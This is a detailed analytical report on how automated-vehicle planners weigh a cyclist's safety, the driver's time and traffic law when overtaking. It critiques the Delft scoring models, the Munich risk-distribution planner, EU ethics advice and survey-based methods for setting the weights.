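The test also gives some reason to doubt how the model compares following with passing. Participants rated the risk of each ride from 0 to 100, and they rated overtaking by the supposedly automated car as slightly riskier than following. In one analysis, following added 5.5 points to the perceived risk of riding alone, and overtaking added 5.9. Passes at 1.5 metres felt riskier than passes at 3.5 metres, and Oskina and colleagues concluded that only the closer passes felt riskier than being followed. They judged following safer for short distances,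 but overtaking by a human driver preferable for longer ones.

The Delft formulas rate close following as much worse for a cyclist than a close pass, while the people on the bicycles found the close pass slightly worse. A cyclist with a car three metres behind her for 20 seconds has a score of 0.02. If the car passes promptly at 1.5 metres, her score never falls below 0.27 and returns to 1 as soon as the car is 8 metres ahead.

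For drivers, the supervisor paper cites *Reported pushy driving against cyclists in Germany*, by Hagemeister and Bertram (2024). They showed 695 drivers a sketch of a cyclist who was hard to overtake, and asked how often they tried to make such a cyclist give way and how legitimate they thought this was. The answers are evidence that many drivers become impatient behind bicycles, but they don't measure how many seconds drivers will wait. The figures of 12 metres and 10 seconds are best read as plausible guesses.

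The shape of the curves is also an assumption. Suryana and colleagues defend it by citing Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people give too much weight to small probabilities, which they take to mean that perceived risk rises quickly beyond some threshold. That might apply to a cyclist's fear, but it is an odd argument for the policymaker's score, since a distance across a line is not a probability. In the dissertation, Suryana says he chose the curves for "conceptual clarity rather than empirical optimality" and that researchers still need to calibrate them by experiment.

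### The supervisor and its simulation

The simulated car has a planner that finds a path and a controller that steers and accelerates the car along it. The planner uses A*, a standard search method, to find the path with the lowest total penalty for length, sharp changes of direction, closeness to obstacles, and entry into areas that traffic rules prohibit. The penalty for entering a prohibited area is normally so high that the planner treats the opposite lane much like an obstacle.

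The supervisor calculates the three scores at every time step. If any of them falls below 0.7, it triggers a new search.

Suryana and colleagues simulated the same short trip with and without the supervisor. Without it, the car came up behind the cyclist, braked to avoid a collision, and sped up again whenever the gap grew. It reached its goal in 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, but the driver's fell from the tenth second and ended near zero. The cyclist's score went up and down with the gap but declined overall.

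With the supervisor, the car behaved the same way for the first 11 seconds. At 11.5 seconds the driver's score fell below 0.7, and the planner found a path that briefly crossed into the opposite lane and back. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores fell during the pass, then all three scores returned to 1. The car reached its goal in 18 seconds, so breaking the rule saved 17 seconds.

The printed formula would put the trigger at about 11.8 seconds, a difference too small to matter. More importantly, the driver's score triggered the search. The cyclist's score would have triggered it earlier if the car had come within about 6.2 metres of her, or had spent more than about 6.8 seconds within 8 metres. The car crossed the line because the driver was impatient, before the cyclist's modelled discomfort became serious. Suryana's own guidelines rule out breaking a rule just for the occupants' convenience,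 so by that standard the simulated car should have stayed where it was.

When the supervisor triggers a new search, the planner can temporarily lower the penalty for entering prohibited areas. This change, and not the scores alone, let the car cross into the opposite lane. An engineer could connect the same trigger to a different response, such as dropping back or asking the driver to take over. Suryana and colleagues leave the choice of response outside their study and say that the trigger "does not resolve value conflicts".

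The simulated response would make little sense for some alarms. If the policymaker's score fell below 0.7 because the car was too far over the line, lowering the penalty for crossing would make the car more likely to stay there. The response also conflicts with Raz's account of authority, because it lets an ordinary delay weaken the ban on crossing.

Suryana and colleagues discuss the choice of 0.7 only in practical terms. A lower threshold would leave a party dissatisfied for longer before the car reconsidered, and a higher one would trigger searches too often and use more computing power. The choice is also a moral one, because it determines how long a commuter has to wait before his car starts looking for ways round the law.

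### What a constant of 0.2 decides

All the curves use the same constant, 0.2, but it applies to metres for the policymaker, seconds for the driver, and both for the cyclist, so it does not necessarily treat them evenly. The table shows what it takes to bring each score down to the same level. The figures are this report's own calculations, using the papers' printed formulas with the distance formula corrected.

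| Score | Policymaker: distance over the line | Driver: time within 12 m of the cyclist | Cyclist: distance from the car | Cyclist: time with the car within 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 1 m | 11 s | 7 m | 6 s |
| 0.70 | 1.8 m | 11.8 s | 6.2 m | 6.8 s |
| 0.50 | 3.5 m | 13.5 s | 4.5 m | 8.5 s |
| 0.37 | off the road | 15 s | 3 m | 10 s |
| 0.20 | off the road | 18 s | 0 m | 13 s |
| 0.05 | off the road | 25 s | impossible | 20 s |

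The table sets exchange rates between reasons, and it can do so without anyone choosing a weight. A metre over the line counts as much as one second of waiting after the first ten. If the engineers had measured waiting in minutes and kept the constant at 0.2, a metre over the line would have counted as much as a whole minute, and the car would have waited far longer before crossing. Kozlovski doubts that reasons always have a common unit, but the designers created one here by using the same number for metres and seconds.

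The scores also have different minimums. On the road in the trajectory paper, each lane is 3.5 metres wide, so the policymaker's score can't fall below 0.50 unless the car leaves the road. The driver's score falls to 0.50 after 13.5 seconds of close following and continues towards zero. After 15 seconds, the model therefore treats the driver as worse off than the policymaker would be even if the car drove along the far edge of the wrong lane.

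The score also depends on which part of the car counts as its position. If that is the middle of the car, as is common in simulations, a car 1.9 metres wide can have 95 centimetres of its body over the line and still score 1. A car driving down the exact centre of the oncoming lane would score just over 0.70, so the supervisor would not flag this on the policymaker's behalf.

On the same road, any car that passes the cyclist fails the supervisor paper's formal test, which requires all three scores to stay at or above 0.7 throughout the trip. The cyclist's score stays that high only if the car keeps at least 6.2 metres away, and a road seven metres wide is too narrow for a car to pass her at that distance.

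One manoeuvre meets the requirement, but neither paper tests it. If the car drops back to 13 metres behind the cyclist, it is on its own side of the line, more than 8 metres from her, and outside the 12 metres within which the driver's clock runs. All three scores are then 1, and they stay at 1 even if the car follows her at that distance for an hour. The commuter may miss his meeting, but his score doesn't fall, because it measures time spent close to a bicycle rather than time lost. A score based on minutes lost would reflect the delay.

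### Scoring whole trajectories

The supervisor can detect that something is wrong but cannot compare remedies. The trajectory score does this in four steps:

1. For each candidate trajectory, it calculates every party's score at each time step.
2. It averages each party's scores over the whole trajectory.
3. It multiplies each average by that party's weight and adds the results. The weights add up to 1.
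4. It multiplies the total by a "balance function", which depends on how evenly the designers have set the weights.

The planner can then choose the trajectory with the highest result. A party can have several reasons, each with its own weight, but in the simulation each party has only one.

Suryana and colleagues gave the model four trajectories on the simulated road: passing with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The small-gap pass also scored highest when the driver had most of the weight, but the large-gap pass scored highest when the weights favoured the cyclist, and staying behind did when they favoured the policymaker. When the weights were near the boundary between two choices, a slight change was enough to switch the car from one to the other.

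Surprisingly, giving all three parties equal weight favours the pass that leaves the cyclist the least room. This may be because an exponential curve is steepest at the top, and during a pass the policymaker's score is near the top while the cyclist's is near the bottom. If a car that has just reached the line moves a metre further left, the policymaker's score falls from 1 to 0.82. If that move takes the car from 60 centimetres to 1.6 metres away from the cyclist, her score at that moment rises only from 0.23 to 0.28. The policymaker's score falls by more than three times as much as hers rises, so with equal weights the car scores higher by staying close to her.

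A simplified example shows how this affects whole trajectories. Suppose the car is 10 metres behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, and the driver's score has just reached 0.70. The table compares the car's options over the next 20 seconds, with equal weights. When passing, the car drives at 30 km/h. Its left side is over the line for four seconds in the two wider passes, but it stays in its lane in the narrowest. The thresholds are the supervisor's, because the trajectory paper does not give its own. None of the figures comes from the papers (author's own calculation).

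| Manoeuvre | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 0.6 m | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Pass at 1.5 m | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pass at 2.5 m | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Follow at 10 m | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Follow at 5 m | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Drop back to 13 m | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The three passes rank in the same order as in the Delft result, with the smallest gap first. Following also ranks low, as it did there, if the car follows closely. But dropping back ranks above every pass, because only the few seconds when the car is still within 12 metres count against it.

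The totals for the passes are close, so the way one measures the car's position matters. If one measures from the middle of the car, the pass at 1.5 metres no longer counts as crossing the line, and it beats the pass at 60 centimetres by about a thousandth. A difference that small should not determine how much room a car gives a cyclist.

### How averaging hides a close pass

The cyclist's average score in the table is almost the same for a pass that would frighten most people as for one that leaves her plenty of room, mainly because the score is averaged over 20 seconds. A car travelling 25 km/h faster than the bicycle is within 8 metres of it for only about 2.3 seconds, and her score is 1 for the rest of the time.

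Even a trajectory straight through the cyclist would average 0.94. No car would take it, because the planner excludes collisions separately, but the score reflects little of the danger. The score also depends on the trajectory's length. If the designers scored the next 40 seconds instead of 20, the same close pass would lower her average half as much.

Averaging treats the driver differently, because his dissatisfaction builds up over time. When the car follows within 12 metres, his score is low for nearly the whole trajectory, so his average is low too. The method therefore suits harms that accumulate, such as delay, but works badly for brief ones, such as a close pass.

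In chapter 4 of the dissertation, Suryana presents the plain average as one option among several, including weighted sums and running totals, while the original paper treated the average as part of the method. Designers could also score the cyclist's safety by its worst moment and keep the average for the driver's time.

### The balance function

Suryana and colleagues added the balance function to keep designers from ignoring a party by giving it no weight. They reasoned that a vehicle does not satisfy the tracking condition if it leaves out a relevant person's reasons altogether.

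The function is the product of two parts. The first measures how close the weights are to an ideal distribution, normally one third each. It is 1 minus the ratio of the typical difference between the actual and ideal weights to a measure of the size of the ideal weights. The second part is the smallest ratio of any party's weight to its ideal weight. Both parts are 1 when the weights match the ideal. If any party's weight is zero, the second part is zero, and so is the whole function.

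The paper gives an example in which the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, and reports a balance of 0.487. The printed formula gives a different answer (author's own calculation):

- The weights differ from one third by −0.133, 0.267 and −0.133, which makes the typical difference, the root mean square, 0.189.
- The size of the ideal weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 0.577.
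- Dividing 0.189 by 0.577 gives 0.327, so the first part is 0.673.
- The smallest ratio is 0.2 divided by one third, or 0.6.
- The product of 0.673 and 0.6 is 0.404.

Without the division by 0.577, the formula gives 0.811 × 0.6 = 0.487, so the reported figure seems to come from a version that omits that step. The dissertation repeats both the formula and the figure.

The error doesn't affect what the car does, because the balance function depends only on the weights, which are the same for every trajectory in a comparison. If two trajectories have weighted totals of 0.8 and 0.7, multiplying both by 0.404 gives 0.32 and 0.28, and their order stays the same. For any fixed set of weights above zero, the balance function cannot change which trajectory the planner selects, which is a more basic problem than the error.

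It does not protect a neglected party either. If the cyclist's weight is exactly zero, every trajectory scores zero, so the model cannot rank them. Suryana and colleagues noticed that the scores converge in such cases, which follows from multiplying them all by zero. If her weight is one in a thousand, the model ranks the trajectories almost as if she were not there. All the scores are then very low, but this does not affect the ranking.

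This also undermines some of the claims about the function. The paper suggests that designers who want strict compliance with the law may sometimes have to adjust the balance function as well as the weights, but adjusting the function would not change which trajectory is chosen unless the adjustment made every score zero. The dissertation goes further, concluding that the function ensures proportional representation of everyone's reasons.

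A regulator could use the function to judge the weights themselves, for example by rejecting any set with a balance below 0.5. Companies would have to meet this rule before their cars reached the road, and somebody would still have to explain why equal weights are the ideal. If most people think a cyclist's safety matters more than a commuter's punctuality, weights that reflect their view would score lower than equal weights.

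### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Suryana and colleagues point out that they tested the trajectory score on one car and one cyclist with no oncoming traffic. This is a major limitation because the rule against crossing the line exists to protect oncoming drivers. The policymaker's score falls by the same amount whether the car crosses the line on a blind bend or on a straight road with a view of half a kilometre. The supervisor paper also acknowledges that its thresholds do not capture how human drivers judge oncoming traffic or visibility in hilly country.

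They also say that the model does not determine which weights are right. They started with equal weights to keep the example simple, and accept that real situations often call for unequal ones. In the dissertation's conclusions, Suryana writes that cyclists' safety "consistently received the highest weight", but the main simulation in chapter 4 gives all three parties the same weight.

They also mention as a limit that the model scores compliance by degree, while a police officer may see it as all or nothing. Changing the curve alone would not fix this. If the policymaker's score in the 20-second example dropped to zero whenever any part of the car was over the line, the pass at 1.5 metres would still total 0.89, well ahead of following at 10 metres, because the car is over the line for only four seconds. The score would have to be zero for the whole trajectory to bring the total down to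 0.62 and make following the better choice. Even then, the pass at 60 centimetres would beat following, because the car never touches the line. A stricter score for the rule can therefore make the car pass closer to the cyclist unless the designers also make her score more sensitive to a close pass.

Suryana concludes that the models are not ready for regulators to use. Setting the thresholds and weights requires moral judgement, and researchers would first have to test the models on more complicated roads and with more varied groups of people. Researchers could start with the questionnaire from his expert interviews, which showed the experts a car passing a cyclist and asked them to rate, at seven moments, how far the car was considering each party's wishes, from 0 to 100. They could put the same questions to cyclists, drivers and police officers, and fit the curves to the answers.

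### What the models make visible

The models let people examine the trade-off. In an ordinary planner, the penalty for crossing a line may be one number among dozens, and nothing indicates whose interest it represents. Here a graph shows that the driver's score was falling while the policymaker's stayed at 1, and that the pass reversed this for a few seconds. A company required to publish such a graph would have to admit that its car broke the rule to save the driver time.

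Most of the faults described above are visible because the reasons are expressed as numbers. Anyone can calculate that a metre over the line counts as much as a second's wait, and can object. This is much harder with a system that has learned to drive from examples.

Suryana and colleagues propose two uses for the trajectory score. Designers could set the weights and check that the car behaves as intended. Regulators could work out which weights would have produced a car's behaviour, without seeing the company's software. In the dissertation, Suryana suggests applying the supervisor's scores to public recordings of real automated vehicles, including Waymo's, to look for gaps between what companies say they value and how their cars drive.

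Inferring the weights from a car's behaviour, however, can leave a wide range of possibilities. In the Delft simulation, the small-gap pass ranked first both when the driver had most of the weight and when all three parties had equal weight. A regulator who saw a car squeeze past a cyclist could not tell from the pass alone whether the company had favoured its customer or had tried to treat everyone equally but chosen the curves badly.

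## Weights, limits and fair shares of risk

The Delft trajectory score is a weighted sum of the parties' scores. Designers could combine the same scores in other ways, and how they combine them can change the car's behaviour as much as the weights do.

The table below gives invented figures for a car behind a cyclist. Scores run from 0 to 1, as in the Delft models, but here the driver's score measures lost time, so dropping back does not restore it. The risk columns give the commuter's and the cyclist's chances, in 100 million, of serious injury from the manoeuvre. The commuter's risk is highest in the wide pass, when his car spends longest in the opposite lane.

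| Manoeuvre (invented figures) | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Risk to commuter | Risk to cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1 | 20 |
| Wide pass | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Follow closely | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 8 |
| Drop back | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |

### Five ways to choose a manoeuvre

Under a weighted sum, the car picks the manoeuvre with the highest total. With equal weights, the close pass scores 0.73, dropping back 0.70, the wide pass 0.67 and close following 0.57, so the car makes the close pass. If the designers make the cyclist's weight more than a sixth larger than each of the others, the car drops back. Under this rule, no individual score is too low to accept, because high enough scores for the others can make up for it.

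Designers can prevent this by setting a minimum score. The car then discards any manoeuvre that leaves a party below it and chooses among the rest by another rule. If everyone must score at least 0.35, only the wide pass remains, although it breaks the law. If everyone must score at least 0.5, no manoeuvre qualifies and the car needs a fallback. If only the cyclist must score at least 0.5, the wide pass and dropping back both remain, and with equal weights the car drops back.

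In a strict ranking of concerns, a lower one counts only when the options tie on every higher one. Suppose the total risk of injury comes first, then the law, then the commuter's time. Dropping back has the lowest total risk, 3 in 100 million, so the car drops back. But two manoeuvres almost never have exactly the same risk, so the law and the commuter's time would hardly ever count.

To keep the car from being absurdly cautious, designers could treat small differences in risk as ties. But if they ignore differences of up to 10 in 100 million, safety rules out only the close pass. The law then rules out the wide pass, which leaves following closely and dropping back. The car would tailgate the cyclist because that saves the commuter a little time.

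Protecting the worst-off, which philosophers and engineers call maximin, means choosing the row whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the car makes the wide pass. Dropping back comes last because under this rule the late commuter counts as the worst-off person on the road. If designers apply the rule to injury risk instead, the car drops back, because that minimizes the risk to whoever is in most danger.

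A rule of equal shares picks the manoeuvre with the smallest difference between people's risks. The car makes the wide pass because both people then face a risk of 6. Dropping back would be safer for both, but the cyclist would face twice the commuter's risk. This illustrates what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, which is that someone who cares only about equality may prefer an outcome that is worse for everybody.

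| Rule | Manoeuvre chosen | Cyclist's score | Risk to cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Close pass | 0.3 | 20 |
| Weighted sum, cyclist's weight doubled | Drop back | 0.9 | 2 |
| Minimum of 0.35 for everyone | Wide pass | 0.7 | 6 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the cyclist, then equal weights | Drop back | 0.9 | 2 |
| Strict ranking, safety first | Drop back | 0.9 | 2 |
| Strict ranking, small differences in risk ignored | Follow closely | 0.4 | 8 |
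| Worst-off by score | Wide pass | 0.7 | 6 |
| Worst-off by injury risk | Drop back | 0.9 | 2 |
| Equal shares of risk | Wide pass | 0.7 | 6 |

A rule's name doesn't reliably show whom the rule protects. Despite its name, "protect the worst-off" reliably protects cyclists only if designers compare dangers and leave punctuality out. The table omits the oncoming driver, so her risk was not counted under any of the rules that resulted in the wide pass.

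### European advice on equal protection

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended something close to equal shares of risk. Its chair, Jean-François Bonnefon, had studied people's reluctance to buy cars that might sacrifice them. Its rapporteur, Filippo Santoni de Sio, had helped formulate the tracking condition.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) recommends that pedestrians and cyclists receive "the same level of protection as other road users", and that vehicles adapt to them so that they don't have to adapt to new dangers. It bases this on justice, since pedestrians and cyclists have long been less safe than people in cars.

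The group considers a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash ethical if it follows from the way the car distributes risk all the time, provided the aims are safer roads and equality between categories of road users. It does not say whom the car should hit. A car that routinely leaves cyclists too little room would fail the group's test even without a crash.

Anyone applying the advice has to decide what equal protection means, because the recommendation does not specify whether risk should be equal per kilometre or per trip. If a commuter drives 20 kilometres and a cyclist rides five, equal risk per kilometre gives the cyclist a quarter of the commuter's risk per trip, while equal risk per trip gives the cyclist four times the commuter's risk per kilometre.

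Total crashes alone can't show whether automated vehicles distribute risk fairly. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that a system with fewer crashes could still shift danger from people in vehicles to people outside them. In a hypothetical region, yearly deaths might fall from 80 to 20 among motorists but rise from 20 to 30 among cyclists. Total deaths would halve, even though cyclists would be worse off.

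The group calls traffic rules a means to road safety. It asks policymakers to consider when they should change a rule, when a vehicle may break it, and when the vehicle should hand over so that a human can decide to break it. The British exception for slow bicycles is an example of changing the rule on solid lines. For the car behind the cyclist, six of the Delft experts wanted it to break the rule and pass, and five expected a human to take over.

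### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, researchers in Munich, tried to turn the European advice into software. Their paper, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), describes a planner that contains a version of all five rules. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023.

The planner estimates the risk each candidate trajectory creates for every nearby road user. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated harm from American crash records, using the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle between them and the point of impact. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

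The calculation depends partly on how much each party's speed would change. If a 1,500 kg car at 30 km/h runs into the back of a bicycle at 5 km/h, and the bicycle and rider together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 24 km/h and the car's by about 1.4 km/h (author's own calculation). The cyclist therefore has a much higher harm figure, even before her risk is given extra weight.

For each road user, the planner uses the highest risk at any moment of the trajectory. This avoids the fault in the Delft score, which averages over the whole trajectory and so almost hides a close pass.

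The planner then checks each trajectory against a "maximum acceptable risk", which works like the minimum in the invented example. It can choose a trajectory above the limit only if nothing better is available. In that case it ignores comfort and delay and considers risk alone, as a strict ranking would. Otherwise it picks the trajectory with the lowest total cost. The cost includes comfort, delay and four terms for risk:

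- **Total risk:** the average of all road users' risks.
- **Inequality:** the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **Worst harm:** the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that designers can adjust.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk of people who are themselves responsible for the danger.

Designers set weights for total risk, inequality and worst harm. The car can discount the risk to a person who has broken a rule, but never by 100%. Motor vehicles always bear a small share of responsibility, even when driven well, because their mass makes them dangerous. The car therefore gives slightly more weight to the risk to a cyclist than to the risk to a motor vehicle's occupants.

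Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), tests the limit in a case much like the cyclist's. A simulated car comes up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with lorries approaching. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because staying behind keeps it far below its target speed and the delay counts for more than the risk. With a limit of one ten-millionth on the risk scale, it stays behind. The car needs no rule about scooters or passing distances, but Geisslinger warns that if it looked only one second ahead instead of two, it might not recognise the danger in time.

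### What happened to pedestrians and cyclists

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes against a selfish version, which minimised only the automated car's own risk, and a standard planner with no risk terms. In the 2022 paper, which gave the ethical principles equal weight, the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower than with the selfish planner, while the car's own risks were similar. In the simulated crashes, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar amounts of harm to people outside the car.

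In the dissertation, Geisslinger repeated the test with weights taken from a survey and also ran each principle alone. The table gives the total harm across all simulated crashes, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one person. Geisslinger groups pedestrians and cyclists with everyone else outside the automated car. This report's author calculated the shares and the figures for other vehicles from Geisslinger's results.

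| Planner | Automated car | Other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total | Pedestrians' and cyclists' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 | 27% |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 | 22% |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 | 11% |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 | 4% |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 | 18% |
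| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 | 10% |

The combined planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% compared with the selfish planner. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the automated car. Harm to the car rose by 0.51, but harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice as much. Those people had not chosen to ride in an automated vehicle either, so the argument from consent does not support exposing them to more harm to protect cyclists.

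Minimising total risk protected pedestrians and cyclists nearly as well as the combination did. This fits the earlier argument that counting every injury equally already favours cyclists. The inequality term alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but harm to the automated car was 58% higher than when the planner minimised total risk.

Considering only the worst possible harm was almost as bad as ignoring risk altogether, likely because this principle ignores probability. A planner that follows it may accept a much larger chance of a broken leg to avoid a very small chance of death.

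When Geisslinger added a risk limit of one in 100,000 to the combined planner, everyone became safer, but their shares of the harm didn't change. Total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, though a limit ten times stricter raised it again. Other vehicles in the simulation follow fixed paths and never react, so a car that slows down to stay within a strict limit may get hit from behind.

For the same reason, the simulations could not test the responsibility discount. Many scenes were also deliberately dangerous, and there were few crashes to compare, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen on real roads, though they are better evidence that the choice of principle matters.

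### Objections, and a newer planner

The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo published a criticism of the planner in 2023. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise the objections that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that some of these principles can directly oppose each other. Suryana and colleagues report a complaint that, with planners of this kind, it isn't clear how the designers selected the principles, how conflicts between them are resolved, or how the results fit the law and public expectations.

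Geisslinger and colleagues trace the worst-harm term to John Rawls's theory of justice, but Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives, not about single decisions in which someone faces a tiny chance of injury. The simulation suggests that a principle can do badly when engineers apply it in a setting so different from its original one.

The conflict between principles is less of a problem. Geisslinger argues in his dissertation that any single principle gives unacceptable answers in some scenario, so he combines several. He also measured how often they disagree. In some scenes, the best trajectories under two principles were more than ten metres apart after two seconds. This justifies using more than one principle but does not show how much weight each should have. Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights to a future "social consensus".

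Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated car, although the same manoeuvre can look quite different to someone else. A car approaching a cyclist from behind may have its exact path planned, but the cyclist may not know the car is there.

Their planner, released in February 2026, therefore calculates two risks for each encounter, one from the car's side and one from the other road user's. The two can differ because a collision would injure one party more, as with a cyclist and a car, or because one party is less able to predict what the other will do. The "collective" version averages the two risks, the "egoistic" version uses only the car's, and the "altruistic" version uses only those of everyone else.

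In 683 simulated scenes at junctions, at merges and on a motorway, the collective planner put 7.5% to 8.7% more risk on the automated car than the egoistic planner did, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner produced the most risk overall because it exposed the car to so much danger.

The idea suits the cyclist well because the collective planner drives more cautiously when other people are unsure what the car will do, so it should hold back behind someone who cannot see it. It also drives more assertively when it estimates that others can predict its movements, and in one scene it merged into a narrow gap for that reason. A mistake about what a cyclist has noticed could be dangerous. Models of how other people see an automated car are at an early stage, so the researchers set the uncertainty by hand at low, moderate or high. Their percentages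 pool all other road users, so they do not show how much a cyclist would gain.

### Manufacturers and regulators as judges

A manufacturer has the sensor data and the engineers, and it has to put some number into the software even if nobody specifies one. But it also has a commercial motive to favour its customers, and Geisslinger and colleagues warn that this could expose weaker road users to more risk.

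Outsiders would find this hard to detect. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners drove almost alike in any single scene, and the difference emerged only over many scenes. A cyclist who feels crowded by one car therefore can't tell whether its maker gave her safety too little weight. Geisslinger suggests that regulators could require companies to disclose how they meet ethical requirements, or test vehicles in scenes where the principles conflict. Companies may resist disclosure to protect trade secrets, and disclosure is of little use when nobody can interpret the software.

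Regulators have more authority to decide, and European law already sets some limits. According to Geisslinger, EU rules of August 2022 forbid a fully automated vehicle from prioritising the protection of its occupants over that of people outside it. They also require its collision-avoidance strategy to account for people's vulnerability. These requirements seem to exclude the selfish planner but allow a wide range of other weights. The planner that minimised total risk and the one that minimised inequality would probably both comply.

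National legislators have been similarly reluctant to fix the details. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits Germany with leading the world in regulation with its 2021 act, but describes the act's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". Legislators may have good reason to leave technical values to others, since they cannot pass a new law every time the software changes, but someone accountable still has to approve those values.

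### The Moral Machine and popular preference

Researchers can ask people for their preferences instead of deciding for them. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. The potential victims differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status. They could be people or animals, passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions, made in ten languages by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

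Many philosophers object that popularity does not justify a preference. Visitors to the site also tended to save people of high social status over the homeless, and hardly anyone thinks this gives engineers a reason to build cars that do the same. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected distinctions by age or sex, so regulators have already refused to follow one of the survey's strongest results.

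The objection is especially strong for cyclists. If most respondents drive and few cycle, averaging their answers gives more influence to people who would gain from a closer pass than to those who would suffer from it. Even though this counts people's preferences fairly, it could still be unfair to the minority who cycle.

Preferences may still have a smaller role. Hölzer reviews a 2025 book in which Paulo and Kirchmair present the dispute as a dialogue. Professor Principia dismisses surveys as "large-scale trivialization of the relevant issues", while Professor Skeptico denies that the preferences they record are worthless. Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that policymakers need to combine public opinion with moral theory and human rights, and that morality is found neither in academic theory alone nor simply in what most people think. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of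 Self-Driving Cars* accepts the Moral Machine's methodological limits but holds that public preferences remain important.

That seems right if preferences are used as a check. A survey can show that people find a rule intolerable, or that they have noticed a consideration the experts missed. But finding a prejudice in a survey does not make it a reason. People are also not always as selfish as car companies might fear. Krügel reports that participants in a survey experiment about risk were willing to take risks themselves for the benefit of other road users.

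### A survey that set a planner's weights

Geisslinger's weights came from the TUM Ethical Vehicle Experiment, in which members of the public answered nine online questions that did not mention cars or roads. Each question described two unnamed people and two options, and gave each person's chance of being harmed and how severe the harm would be. Participants judged as outside observers. The design borrows Rawls's idea of a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position.

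In the sample question, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other unhurt. The second gives one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4, and the other a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 in both cases. Someone who cares about equality should choose the second option, where the risks are 0.28 and 0.20, while someone who wants to avoid the worst harm should choose the first. Each answer narrows down the weights that could explain a participant's choices.

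Geisslinger had 247 participants after discarding people who had clicked through too fast. On average, their answers implied a weight of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst harm and 11.7% for equality. A combination of the three principles could explain all nine answers for 81% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random.

The survey shows that ordinary people's judgements can set a planner's weights, but these weights have little authority. Geisslinger advertised the survey on LinkedIn and in a journal article. Four in five participants were men, and most were German and in their twenties. Opinions also varied widely, and Geisslinger acknowledges that their average is a compromise, not a consensus. He suggests asking people in future whether they could accept a proposed setting, which is a different question from what they would choose themselves.

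A more serious problem is that survey participants gave the least weight to equality, the principle that best protected pedestrians and cyclists in the simulations. They gave a third of the weight to avoiding the worst harm, which protected these road users badly when used alone. Participants could not have known this, because they were choosing between abstract risks to two strangers. Some might have answered differently if they had seen how much harm cyclists suffered under each principle.

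A panel of cyclists, pedestrians, drivers and bus passengers could meet several times to watch simulations, question engineers and reconsider their views before recommending a passing distance or a limit on risk. Bonnefon and colleagues similarly say the public should have the tools to scrutinise and question automated vehicles. The panel would need to reserve places for people who walk and cycle. None of the 18 experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed took part as a representative of cyclists or pedestrians, and Britain's duty to consult organisations representing road users does not guarantee either group a place.

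Panels have weaknesses too. They have few members, the people who volunteer may have unusually strong views, and whoever selects the simulations can steer the result. A company or minister can also ignore the panel's recommendations. These would have more influence if the regulator had to adopt them or publish its reasons for refusing.

### People who cannot take part

A six-year-old does not buy cars, vote or fill in surveys. If manufacturers set the weights, she depends on their conscience, the courts, and their fear of bad publicity if a car hits a child. Regulators owe her protection even though she cannot vote, but they hear more often from companies than from children. Parents and schools can lobby regulators on her behalf.

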